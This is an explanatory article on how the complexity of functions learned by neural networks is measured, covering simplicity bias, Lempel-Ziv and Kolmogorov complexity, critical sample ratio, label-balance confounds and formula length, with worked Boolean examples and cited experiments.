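# Measuring the complexity of functions learned by neural networks

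## What it means to measure a learned function's complexity

A neural network learns a function, which is a rule that assigns an output to every input, such as a label to every photograph. Modern networks have enough adjustable numbers to memorize their training examples, yet after training they usually predict well on new examples. One popular explanation is that networks tend to learn simple functions, which researchers call simplicity bias, and that simple functions often predict well on new data.

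Testing the explanation requires a numerical measure of a function's complexity. Researchers have proposed many, including how far the list of outputs compresses, how often a small change of input changes the output, and how many flat pieces make up the function. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, still describe a broadly applicable measure as elusive. Simplicity bias is therefore best defined as a tendency of a network or its training to yield functions of low complexity, under a stated measure, more often than a stated baseline would. Much of the disagreement in the field arises because researchers leave the measure or the baseline unstated.

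### From weights to functions

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds an offset and applies a fixed non-linear function. The usual function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's error on the training examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of those examples.

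For a fixed architecture, each setting of the weights gives exactly one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

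Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one bit, are the cleanest setting for studying the map. A function's truth table, the string of its outputs in a fixed order of inputs, describes it fully. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023) orders the inputs by their value as binary numbers. For two bits the order is 00, 01, 10, 11, so the function that returns 1 when exactly one bit is 1 has the truth table 0110. A table for n bits has 2^n rows, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. Seven bits give 128 rows and 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

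For this seven-bit case, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output, which has 2,001 parameters, including biases. They checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions, so any tendency towards simple functions would not be due to an inability to express complex ones.

### Four objects that can be complex

The obvious object to measure is the input-output function itself. Such a measure gives two networks the same score whenever they produce the same outputs, whatever their weights. Zhang and colleagues argue for measuring the input-output function for this reason.

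A second possible object of measurement is the network's internal representations, the numbers its hidden layers produce for each input. Two networks can compute the same function even if the hidden activity of one spans forty independent directions and that of the other spans only three. A low number of directions therefore describes how a network arranges its inputs, and concluding that its function is simple requires a further argument.

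Other measures are based on the weights, such as how large they are, how flat the error surface is around them, or how much of the surrounding weight space does about equally well. The doubling-and-halving trick is a problem for many of these measures because it changes the sizes of the weights without changing the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues, citing earlier work by Dinh and co-authors, note that this sort of rescaling can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one.

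Finally, one can measure the learning procedure together with its data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as the compression of a set of labels. A model's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the labels given the model. This length depends on the learner, because relevant built-in knowledge can reduce the number of bits needed.

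The total also depends on the amount of data. Suppose model B takes 1,000 more bits to describe than model A but saves a tenth of a bit on every label. With fewer than 10,000 examples, A gives the shorter total, and with more, B does. A claim that a network found "the simplest solution" in this sense is therefore incomplete without the size of the training set.

### Three claims under one name

The literature uses "simplicity bias" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

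One claim is that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. To test this, researchers draw a network's weights at random many times and record which function it computes each time. The fraction of draws that yield a function f estimates the function prior P(f), the probability that a randomly weighted network computes f. The natural baseline is a uniform draw from all 2^128 functions, under which a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues took up to 10^10 draws and saw some functions repeatedly, with frequencies that ranged as widely as the sample size allowed. The repeats alone show only that the distribution is uneven. Showing that it favours simple functions requires measuring the complexity of the frequent ones, which turned out to have highly compressible truth tables.

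A simple function may still be rare, even though frequent functions are simple. Mingard and colleagues give a five-bit function whose truth table is "1001" repeated eight times. This table is very regular, but the function never appeared in 10^8 random draws.

Random weights can produce mostly complex functions even when each simple function is more probable than each complex one, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues built such a case from a ten-layer network with an S-shaped activation (tanh) in place of the ReLU. With very large random weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, yet most draws were complex. With smaller weights, the probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, much as in a ReLU network. This even spread gives simple functions far more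 probability than choosing uniformly among all functions would, but not a majority.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the stronger result that virtually all of its random ReLU networks had low complexity. Those networks had two continuous inputs rather than seven bits, and their architectures were also different, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show that the proportion of random networks with low complexity depends on the set-up.

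Teney and colleagues also found that the bias comes from particular components, including ReLUs. For contrast, they built a network from sine waves that isn't biased towards any frequency, and with random weights its outputs look like white noise. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard and co-authors used a simple measure, the balance of ones and zeros in a function's truth table. They proved that very wide ReLU networks become more biased towards unbalanced tables as layers are added.

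Another claim is that training finds simple functions first and complex ones later. Testing it means comparing the network with itself at other points in the same run. A fair test also has to control for the data, since a simple pattern may come first only because it accounts for more of the labels. The simple and complex parts of the target should therefore matter equally. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies that find this order under different measures. But learning simple functions first doesn't mean the final function is simple. A network can learn the coarse pattern early and then memorize noise, and networks do reach perfect training accuracy on images with random labels.

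The remaining claim, that the final function is simpler than other functions that fit the same data, matters most for generalization. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, the other 64 outputs were free, so 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fitted the training data perfectly. Their "unbiased learner" picks one of these functions uniformly at random and does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. The trained networks did much better when the target was simple, but this advantage faded as the target grew more complex. Knowing the target's complexity also helps, because simple data can force any learner to choose a simple function. The small-weight network usually learned a function simpler than its target, while the large-weight network usually learned a more complex one.

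That comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of architecture. To do that, the baseline should be random weights that happen to fit the data. If SGD finds the same functions with the same probabilities, the preference existed before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on one seven-bit target with 118 training inputs. They used two variants of SGD, because plain SGD did not reach zero error, and approximated the probabilities for random weights. The probabilities from SGD and from random weights agreed closely, with some scatter, but the agreement was much worse when the calculation assumed a smaller spread of weights. I therefore consider the result suggestive rather than settled.

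None of the three claims implies that simplicity is good. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and Jiang (2025) replaced ReLUs with learned activation functions that favour more complex functions, and performance improved on tabular data and some regression tasks. On images, the best learned activations were nearly identical to the standard ones.

### The choices behind a measure

Measuring a function's complexity requires choosing which inputs to evaluate it on. It is possible to use every input when inputs are seven bits long, but not when they are photographs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 images and treated the network's labels on them as the whole function. Teney and colleagues evaluate networks on a regular grid, which is practical for two input dimensions but not for the hundreds in even a small image. Zhang and colleagues evaluate networks along straight lines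 between pairs of data points, so their score depends on the data distribution as well as the network.

A classifier computes a raw score and then applies a threshold to get a label, so its measured complexity also depends on which of the two is measured. Mingard and colleagues set the label to 1 when the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the score 5 + sin(100x) always gives the label 1, because it never drops below 4. A measure based on frequency correctly rates the score as complex because it oscillates rapidly, while a measure based on labels correctly rates the constant label as simple as a function can be.

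The description language matters more and is harder to justify. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the truth table, which no algorithm can compute in general. It also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for a string of only 128 bits that amount may be larger than the differences of interest. Practical measures use narrower descriptions, such as repeated substrings, logical formulas, waves or polynomials. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) instead multiplies the order of a function's highest non-zero derivative by that derivative's share of the total magnitude of all the derivatives. A constant scores zero, but even a gentle sine wave gets no finite score because it has non-zero derivatives of every order.

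The description language also includes the order in which the truth table lists the function's inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that this order can affect the compressed length even though it is not a property of the function. They expect the effect to be negligible for a simple order such as counting upwards. A scrambled order could make a periodic sequence of outputs look random.

The last step is estimation. A sample of 10^8 random networks is too small to measure probabilities below 10^-8, and a function that appears only once may be far rarer than its frequency suggests, so Valle Pérez and colleagues drop such points from their plots. Zhang and colleagues fit polynomials up to a maximum degree on a finite number of lines, so their estimate depends on that degree and the number of lines.

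Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on seven-bit functions and found that they all correlate, though they differ in which regularities they capture. But the functions came from random networks, which rarely produce functions on which the measures disagree. Mingard and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody had made such a comparison for the popular image datasets.

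### Six test functions

Hand-picked functions are a harder test. The seven input bits are x1 to x7, with x1 the leading digit, and v is the number from 0 to 127 that they represent in binary.

| Function | Output is 1 when | Truth table | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | 128 zeros | 0 |
| Single bit | x1 is 1 | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 64 |
| Majority | at least four of the seven bits are 1 | starts 0000000000000001 | 64 |
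| Parity | an odd number of bits are 1 | starts 0110100110010110 | 64 |
| Remainder mod 5 | v leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5 | "01001" 25 times, then "010" | 51 |
| Typical random | a fair coin, tossed once per input, came up heads | no usable pattern | about 64 |

The constant function should have the lowest complexity under any reasonable measure. A function that returns a single input bit seems almost as simple, but it tests whether a measure depends on the order of the truth table. If the function returned x7 instead of x1, its table would be "01" repeated 64 times, although only the name of the bit has changed.

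Majority depends on all seven bits through a simple test of whether their sum exceeds 3.5, which a single threshold unit can compute. Parity also depends on all seven bits and has an equally short rule, but networks are reputed to learn it badly. Mingard and colleagues found that a network trained on parity can do worse than chance on unseen inputs.

The remainder function shows that a function can be regular in its truth table without being regular in its input bits. The table repeats the same five symbols from left to right, but the network receives seven separate bits, and no small group of them determines the remainder.

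A "typical" random function is one whose table has close to 64 ones and no description much shorter than the table itself. Nearly all of the 2^128 tables are like this, but the word "typical" is necessary because a coin could land tails 128 times and produce the constant function.

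## Lempel-Ziv compression of the output string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it: C_U(x) = min { l(q) : U(q) = x }, where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, q is a program that prints x and then stops, and l(q) is the program's length in bits. A table of 128 zeros has a very short program, but for most tables the shortest program is little more than a print command followed by the table itself.

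Most tables are like this because there are 2^128 tables but fewer than 2^119 programs of at most 118 bits, and each program prints at most one table. Fewer than one table in 512 therefore has a program at least ten bits shorter than the table itself. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of available programs, so the number of tables with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running every program shorter than the string to see which ones print it gives only an upper limit, because some programs never stop and no general procedure can tell these from slow ones. The limit may fall if the programs run longer. Other methods fail too. If a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That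 longer program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it printed would have a short description, which is a contradiction.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two general-purpose computers U and V, there is a constant c such that |C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x, because each computer can run programs written for the other using an interpreter of fixed length. But the constant can be large, and Mingard and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of computer can make any given string arbitrarily simple. They also cite a proof that computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity need not agree with each other even as strings grow without limit, so the theory cannot fully justify a practical measure.

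### Counting words in a truth table

The usual substitute in this literature comes from a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch from the current position that has not occurred before. An earlier occurrence may overlap the word but must start before it.

Parity on four bits has the truth table 0110100110010110, which splits as follows.

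| Word | Why the word ends there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing comes before it |
| 1 | There is no earlier 1 |
| 10 | 1 has occurred, but 10 has not |
| 100 | 10 has occurred, but 100 has not |
| 1100 | 110 has occurred, but 1100 has not |
| 1011 | 101 has occurred, but 1011 has not |
| 0 | The string ends |

The last word is unfinished, since 0 has occurred before, but it still counts. The total is seven words.

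A function that returns the first of the four bits has the table 0000000011111111, which gives only three words: 0, 00000001 and 1111111. The second word is long because, under the overlap rule, each zero after the first counts as a repeat of the zero before it, so the word continues until the first 1.

To turn these counts into a complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis. For a string x of length L,

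K_LZ(x) = (log2 L / 2) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)],

where N is the number of words. Pointing to one of L positions takes log2 L bits, so the formula allows roughly one pointer per word. Averaging the two reading directions gives a finer scale. Constant strings are an exception. They would split into two words, but the definition gives them the value log2 L, half of what the general formula would produce.

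Parity's table reads the same in both directions, so its complexity is (4/2) × (7 + 7) = 28. The function that returns the first input bit has complexity (4/2) × (3 + 3) = 12, as does the one that returns the last. Returning either of the two middle bits gives four words in each direction and a complexity of 16, so the order of the table affects the result.

The score of 28 is larger than the string's 16 bits, so Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity is not the length of an actual compressed file. Only comparisons between strings of the same length are meaningful.

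One can apply the same procedure by hand to five of the six seven-bit test functions, for which L is 128 and log2 L is 7.

| Function | Words forwards + backwards | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | fixed by definition | 7 |
| Single bit (x1) | 3 + 3 | 21 |
| Remainder mod 5 | 5 + 4 | 31.5 |
| Majority | 10 + 10 | 70 |
| Parity | 13 + 13 | 91 |

Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 tables uniformly at random and found scores of up to about 179, well above parity's score. The remainder function scores less than half as much as majority, because the measure gives lower scores to tables with more repetition, regardless of how the input bits produce it.

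### Why complex functions should be rare

The argument that random networks favour compressible functions comes from algorithmic information theory. If a computer runs programs whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(-l), so a string x with Kolmogorov complexity K(x) appears with probability at least 2^(-K(x)). In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that the total probability, over all programs that print the string, exceeds this bound by at most a constant factor. His theorem uses a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no valid program is the beginning of another. Strings with short descriptions are therefore exponentially more likely to arise by chance.

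Part of the argument still applies to neural networks, which are not general-purpose computers, because it holds for any simple procedure that turns random inputs into outputs. Someone who knows the procedure can, in principle, compute the probability P(x) of every output and give each one a code of about −log2 P(x) bits. The code and a description of the procedure are enough to reconstruct x, so K(x) is at most −log2 P(x) plus a constant. This rearranges to P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + constant).

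Dingle, Camargo and Louis put a computable estimate in place of K. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply their result to networks, with the random weights as input and the function f as output:

P(f) ≲ 2^(-aK(f) + b).

The numbers a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on f. If a is 1, every ten extra units of complexity lower the upper bound on the probability of f by a factor of about 1,000. Replacing true Kolmogorov complexity with LZ is the weakest step, because no theorem guarantees that LZ tracks it for the functions a network produces.

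Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for the bound to be useful:

- The procedure must be simple compared with its typical outputs.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can differ.
- The number of outputs must be large.
- The procedure must be non-linear.
- It must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex to LZ.

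The first condition holds for a network because the procedure "fill in these weights and evaluate every input" has a short description, whereas writing out a typical n-bit function takes 2^n bits. The last condition is the hardest to check, and Valle Pérez and colleagues support it only indirectly, by noting that no function in their samples had both high probability and high LZ complexity.

The bound is an upper limit on a function's probability, so it rules out functions that are both complex and common. A simple function may still have a probability far below the bound, as the repeated "1001" table does. Mingard and colleagues explain such cases by the weights that produce them. A result for discrete inputs implies that outputs far below the bound come from inputs that are simpler than average, and few inputs are that simple. These exceptions should therefore have little probability in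 total, although applying the result to a network requires treating its continuous weights as discrete.

The bound also does not prove that a bias exists, because a procedure that made every output equally likely would satisfy it with a suitable choice of b. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks are biased.

### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues answered it for their seven-bit ReLU network. They drew its weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and the choice made very little difference to how unevenly the probability was spread. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed

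P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128),

where r is the rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It implies that the most common function takes up about 1.1% of all draws and that probabilities over the whole set of functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. Even the largest sample, of 10^10 draws, covers only the first ten or so of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation.

Across 10^8 draws, frequency fell roughly exponentially as LZ complexity rose, as the bound suggests. The pattern was similar for two other measures, the size of the smallest logical formula found and the sensitivity of the output to changed input bits.

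Depth had a less regular effect. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could express more of them. Further layers, up to eight, moved the distribution back towards simple functions.

The same group then trained the network on target functions of different complexities. They used a variant of SGD that tracks the network's errors and more often picks the examples it gets wrong. Error on unseen inputs rose with the LZ complexity of the target, even among targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros. On truly random targets, the network did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

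These results are consistent with the idea that networks generalize because they are biased toward simple functions. But every network in the experiment had much the same bias, so some other property they shared could have produced the good performance. A stronger test would have to vary the bias and measure whether the error changes with it.

### Changing the strength of the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint. They used their ten-layer tanh network, with 40 units per layer, because the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the scale of the random weights. They varied this scale from 1 to 8.

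Large weights put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Two inputs that differ in one bit can then have unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, the raw outputs for different inputs become independent. Each input is then equally likely to get either label, and all functions are equally likely. A ten-layer network with a weight scale of 8 only approaches this limit, so some of the bias remains.

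For each scale, the group estimated the function prior from 10^8 random draws. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the networks had far lower test error at scale 1 than at scale 8. On very complex targets, they did badly at both scales.

Changing the weight scale changes the course of training as well as the prior, so the comparison alone does not show that the prior is responsible for the difference. The group also calculated which complexities to expect without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about one in 850 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, the group multiplied this probability for the most accurate functions by the prior probability of that level. The product predicted the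 complexities of the functions that the trained networks learned, for both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes. Since the calculation uses only the prior and the data, its success is good evidence that the prior accounts for most of the difference.

Another experiment used 100 training inputs, which leaves 2^28 possible functions, few enough to check one by one. The group set a limit on LZ complexity and discarded every function above it. For a learner that picks uniformly at random from the remaining functions, test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity and rose steadily as the limit was raised. Raising the limit made little difference for the scale-1 network, because it rarely learned the functions this added. In 10,000 samples, the scale-1 network produced no solutions with complexity much above 70, while the scale-8 network produced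 no solutions with complexity much below 70.

Enough data can also overcome an unfavourable prior. When trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, the networks generalized well on parity and on a table that repeats "1001". They had done poorly on the five-bit versions, with only 16 training inputs.

The no-free-lunch theorems state that all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible targets, so a learner that prefers simple functions can do better on simple targets only by doing worse on others. The loss on each of the others can be tiny, because under an ideal measure half of all functions have the maximum complexity, and a tiny loss on each of these is enough to offset a large gain on the few simple ones.

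### Why the exponent matters

The scale-8 network usually learns complex functions because they so greatly outnumber the simple ones. Whether numbers win in this way depends on how steeply the prior falls. If there are about 2^K functions with complexity K, and each has a probability of about 2^(-K), the probability of the whole level is

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(-K) = 1,

before rescaling so that the levels add up to one. All levels are then equally probable. A network with such a prior has a reasonable chance of producing a simple function or a complex one, and the training data decide between them.

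If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, so that each function's probability falls as 2^(-0.9K), the total probability of a complexity level grows as 2^(0.1K), and a level 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times more probable. With 2^(-0.5K), the factor is about 10^15. Complex functions are then more probable as a group because there are so many of them, and a learner can easily find one that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. If the probabilities fell faster than 2^(-K), the network would have trouble reaching complex functions when the data required them.

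The upper bound is not enough for this argument, because it would hold even if every function were far less probable than the bound allows. For the levels to balance, a large share of the probability at each level must come from functions whose probability is close to the bound. Mingard and colleagues added up the draws at each LZ score at scale 1 and found a nearly even spread, which is direct evidence of this balance.

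Mingard and colleagues overstate the result in their abstract when they write that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. LZ scores of random tables reach about 179, but there are only 2^128 functions, so the number of functions with LZ score K cannot be 2^K for every K. They acknowledge in the preprint that LZ stretches the upper end of the scale. The experiments show an approximate balance under LZ, while the exact balance applies to an ideal measure that cannot be computed.

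### From truth tables to images

LZ complexity depends on the order in which the outputs are listed, so that order has to be meaningful. A sample of 1,000 photographs has no natural order, and shuffling it would change the classifier's score.

Both groups therefore use the critical sample ratio (CSR) for images. An input in the sample is critical if the network gives a different label to some other input within a chosen distance r of it. The CSR is the fraction of the sample that is critical, and it roughly indicates how dense the network's decision boundaries are near the data. For Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues count an input as critical if flipping one of its bits changes the output.

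Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and drew 250 sets of random weights for a four-layer convolutional network. With 1,000 images there are too many possible labellings for any to recur, so they could not estimate probabilities by counting and instead calculated them from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide network. More probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio (CSR), and the correlation was strong.

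Mingard and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drew 20,000 sets of random weights for a ten-layer tanh network at weight scales 1 and 2. The larger scale produced functions with a much higher CSR. They also trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 digits with correct labels, and with 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted. As in the Boolean experiments, the networks with the stronger bias did much better when the labels were correct, and their advantage shrank as corruption increased. Test error on CIFAR-10 also rose with weight scale and depth.

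The critical sample ratio (CSR) measures how often a label changes near the data, whereas the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) score is lower the more the list of labels repeats itself. Among the seven-bit test functions, a single input bit and parity both have a CSR of 1, because every input has a neighbour with the opposite output, but their LZ scores are 21 and 91 respectively. Majority has a lower CSR, 70/128 or about 0.55, because only inputs with three or four ones have a neighbour with the opposite output.

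The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a network has memorized coin-toss labels for 1,000 well-separated images and keeps each label fixed within distance r of its image. Its CSR is zero, although no program much shorter than the list of labels could print them.

CSR and LZ correlate on the functions that random seven-bit networks produce, which gives some reason to expect a link on images. But nobody has counted how many image classifiers there are at each value of CSR, so the argument that a 2^(-K) prior cancels the growth in their number has not been tested directly on images. Mingard and colleagues say that the image systems are too large for the calculation they made on Boolean functions, and they rely on the resemblance between the two sets of results. The image experiments support the narrower conclusion that random networks tend to produce labellings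 with few boundaries near the data, and that weakening this bias is associated with higher test error.

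## Formula length and objections to the compression estimate

There are several objections to using Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity in place of Kolmogorov complexity. One is that the additive constant in the invariance theorem may be larger than the differences in complexity between strings of only 128 bits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* adds that even for true Kolmogorov complexity, the bound on a function's probability is proven only when the complexity is large enough.

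A shift in K(f) that is the same for every function does not matter, because the free constant b in the bound P(f) ≲ 2^(-aK(f) + b) can absorb it. But the theorem also allows the shift to differ between functions, and the only defence against that objection is empirical. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar results with other complexity measures, which they treat as a sign of robustness. The results on 128-bit tables are safest to read as statements about LZ itself, which has a fixed definition and no unknown constant.

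The score also depends on the order in which the table lists the inputs. Mingard (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, replies that the order is part of the description. Anyone who has the output string and the rule for listing the inputs can rebuild the function, so the function's complexity is at most the string's plus the rule's. Counting upwards is a very short rule. A scrambled order might make an irregular table compress well, but the scrambling would then need a long description.

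This deals with scrambled orders, but even under the counting order, the seven functions that return a single input bit get two different scores: 21 for x1 and x7, and 28 for the other five. A fully connected network with independent, identically distributed weights computes all seven with equal probability. Scores reach about 179, so errors of this size add noise to the relation between probability and complexity but are unlikely to have created it.

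LZ also detects little besides repetition, so it overestimates the complexity of strings such as the digits of π. Mingard notes that a few of the strings with the highest scores come from simple constructions that exploit the algorithm. LZ mostly errs by overestimating complexity because a parse is itself a description. A string that splits into only a few words really is compressible, whereas a large number of words may only mean that the algorithm missed the pattern. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that frequent functions have low LZ scores, but it does undermine the claim that a rare or badly learned function must be complex.

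### When one label dominates

A table may also have a low LZ score only because most of its entries have the same label. A table with three ones among 128 entries is mostly long runs of zeros, so it compresses well wherever the ones are. If random networks tend to give most inputs the same label, probability will correlate with LZ even if the networks are no more likely to arrange the labels in a pattern than at random.

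*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* measures the balance of labels by their entropy,

H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p),

where p is the fraction of inputs with label 1. The entropy is 1 when the labels are equally common and 0 when the function is constant. The paper's main theorem concerns the perceptron, a single unit that returns 1 when a weighted sum of its input bits is above zero. This perceptron has no offset, and its weights come from a distribution in which changing the sign of any weight makes no difference to the probability, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. If T is the number of inputs that get label 1, then

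P(T = t) = 2^(-n) for t = 0, 1, ..., 2^n − 1.

A random seven-bit perceptron has a probability of 1/128 of giving label 1 to none of its 128 inputs, and the same probability of giving it to exactly 64. If a fair coin flip decided each label, these probabilities would be 2^(-128) and about 7%.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For example, there might be two input bits, x1 and x2, whose weights have sizes 1 and 2. If both weights are positive, the inputs 01, 10 and 11 get label 1. If only the weight of x2 is positive, 01 and 11 get label 1. If only the weight of x1 is positive, only 10 does, and if neither is positive, no input does. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and they give 3, 2, 1 and 0 inputs with label 1.

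The same happens with n weights. The count equals the number of subsets of the weights' sizes whose total is smaller than the total size of the positive weights. The 2^n subset totals are almost surely all different, so the total for the positive weights has a different rank under each sign pattern, and each pattern gives a different count.

Functions with lopsided labels are therefore individually more probable on average. If F_t is the set of functions with t ones that a perceptron can express, their average probability is 2^(-n) / |F_t|. For seven bits, the constant-zero function is the only one with no ones, so its probability is 1/128, while the seven expressible functions with a single one average 1/896 each. Balanced functions also have a total probability of 1/128 for each value of t, but there are far more of them, so their average is lower. Adding a random offset to the perceptron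 generally shifts more probability to lopsided functions, as does adding ReLU layers.

Label imbalance is therefore a real confounder, but it is also a kind of simplicity. A logical formula for a function can always be written by listing the inputs that have the rarer label, so a function with t ones needs at most n × min(t, 2^n − t) − 1 ANDs and ORs. Three in 128 random seven-bit perceptrons have at most one input with the rarer label, so they need at most six ANDs and ORs. The simplicity bias remains despite the objection, but it may consist entirely of a preference for imbalanced labels.

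To check this, the paper tests 10^8 random seven-bit perceptrons and compares only functions with the same number of ones. Among functions with 64 ones, those with low LZ complexity still tended to be more probable, and the seven most probable were the single-bit functions. The paper also calculates that, for weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the function that returns the last bit has a probability of exactly 2^(-n)/n!. For five bits this is 1/3,840. The 370 expressible functions with 16 ones have a total probability of 1/32, so their average is 1/11,840, and the single-bit function is about three times as probable as the average. With Gaussian weights it is about ten times as probable. The weight distribution doesn't affect the balance of labels, so that balance cannot explain the difference between the uniform and Gaussian results.

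Recoding the inputs as −1 and 1 controls for label balance. A perceptron without an offset then always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so each of its functions has exactly as many ones as zeros, and probability still correlates with LZ complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that test error rises with the target's LZ complexity even when its labels are balanced, which also suggests that LZ complexity captures more than label balance.

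This is good evidence that LZ measures more than label balance. But the within-class comparisons come from perceptrons, which cannot compute parity or most other Boolean functions. How much of the correlation in deeper networks comes from label balance is still unknown.

### Counting literals

Formula length measures complexity in a way that does not depend on the order of the table. A literal is an input bit or its negation, such as x3 or NOT x3. A clause joins literals with AND, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins clauses with OR. Mingard defines the DNF length of a function as the number of literals in its shortest DNF formula, where negating the whole formula is allowed and does not add to the length. The definition uses the shortest formula because repeating a clause makes a formula longer without changing the function. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, so it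 quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows.

Listing the inputs that have the rarer label gives at most 2^(n−1) clauses of n literals each. For seven bits, the maximum length is 64 × 7 = 448 literals.

The thesis uses this measure with a network whose weights encode a formula. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 requires the bit to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 means the bit has no effect. Each unit's offset is 1 minus its number of positive weights. For the clause "x1 AND NOT x2", the weights are 1 and −1 and the offset is 0, so the unit outputs 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 0 otherwise. The output layer computes the OR of the clauses, with an optional negation.

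Each non-zero first-layer weight represents one literal in the formula, so the layer's squared norm, the sum of its squared weights, equals the number of literals. The smallest squared norm with which the network can compute a function is therefore the function's DNF length. This makes the link between small weights and simple functions exact, whereas in ordinary networks it is only a loose intuition.

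### Random clauses

Mingard estimated the function prior of this network by drawing every first-layer weight from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. For four input bits, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. A function's frequency fell roughly exponentially with its DNF length and was much more weakly related to its LZ complexity. For five and seven bits, 10^8 draws were too few for a proper comparison.

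Parities are rarer than other functions of the same DNF length, because adding almost any extra clause changes the function. Four-bit parity has eight clauses, so each of the eight hidden units must hold a different one, in any order. Its probability is 8! × 3^(-32), or about 2 × 10^(-11), so it never appeared.

Label balance is a confounder here as well. A random clause holds for a given seven-bit input with probability 127/2187, or about 6%. A network with 64 such clauses gives the input label 1 (or 0, if the output is negated) if at least one clause holds, which happens about 98% of the time. A typical random network therefore gives about 125 of the 128 inputs the same label. As the hidden layer widens, the probability that a random network computes a constant function approaches 1. Mingard points out that ordinary networks do not depend on width in this way.

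### What weight decay adds

Weight decay is a standard training penalty on large weights. In this network it penalizes literals. Mingard trained the seven-bit version, with 128 hidden units, on random subsets of 16, 32, 64 or 96 inputs. Gradient descent does not suit weights that take only three values, so he used a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a change to one weight and accepts it with probability

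min{1, exp(−κΔL − λΔN)},

where ΔL is the change in error, ΔN the change in norm, and λ the strength of weight decay. With κ = 1,000, the algorithm settles almost entirely on functions that fit the training data. With λ = 0, it samples those functions in proportion to their prior probability. Weight decay multiplies each probability by roughly e^(-λK), where K is the DNF length.

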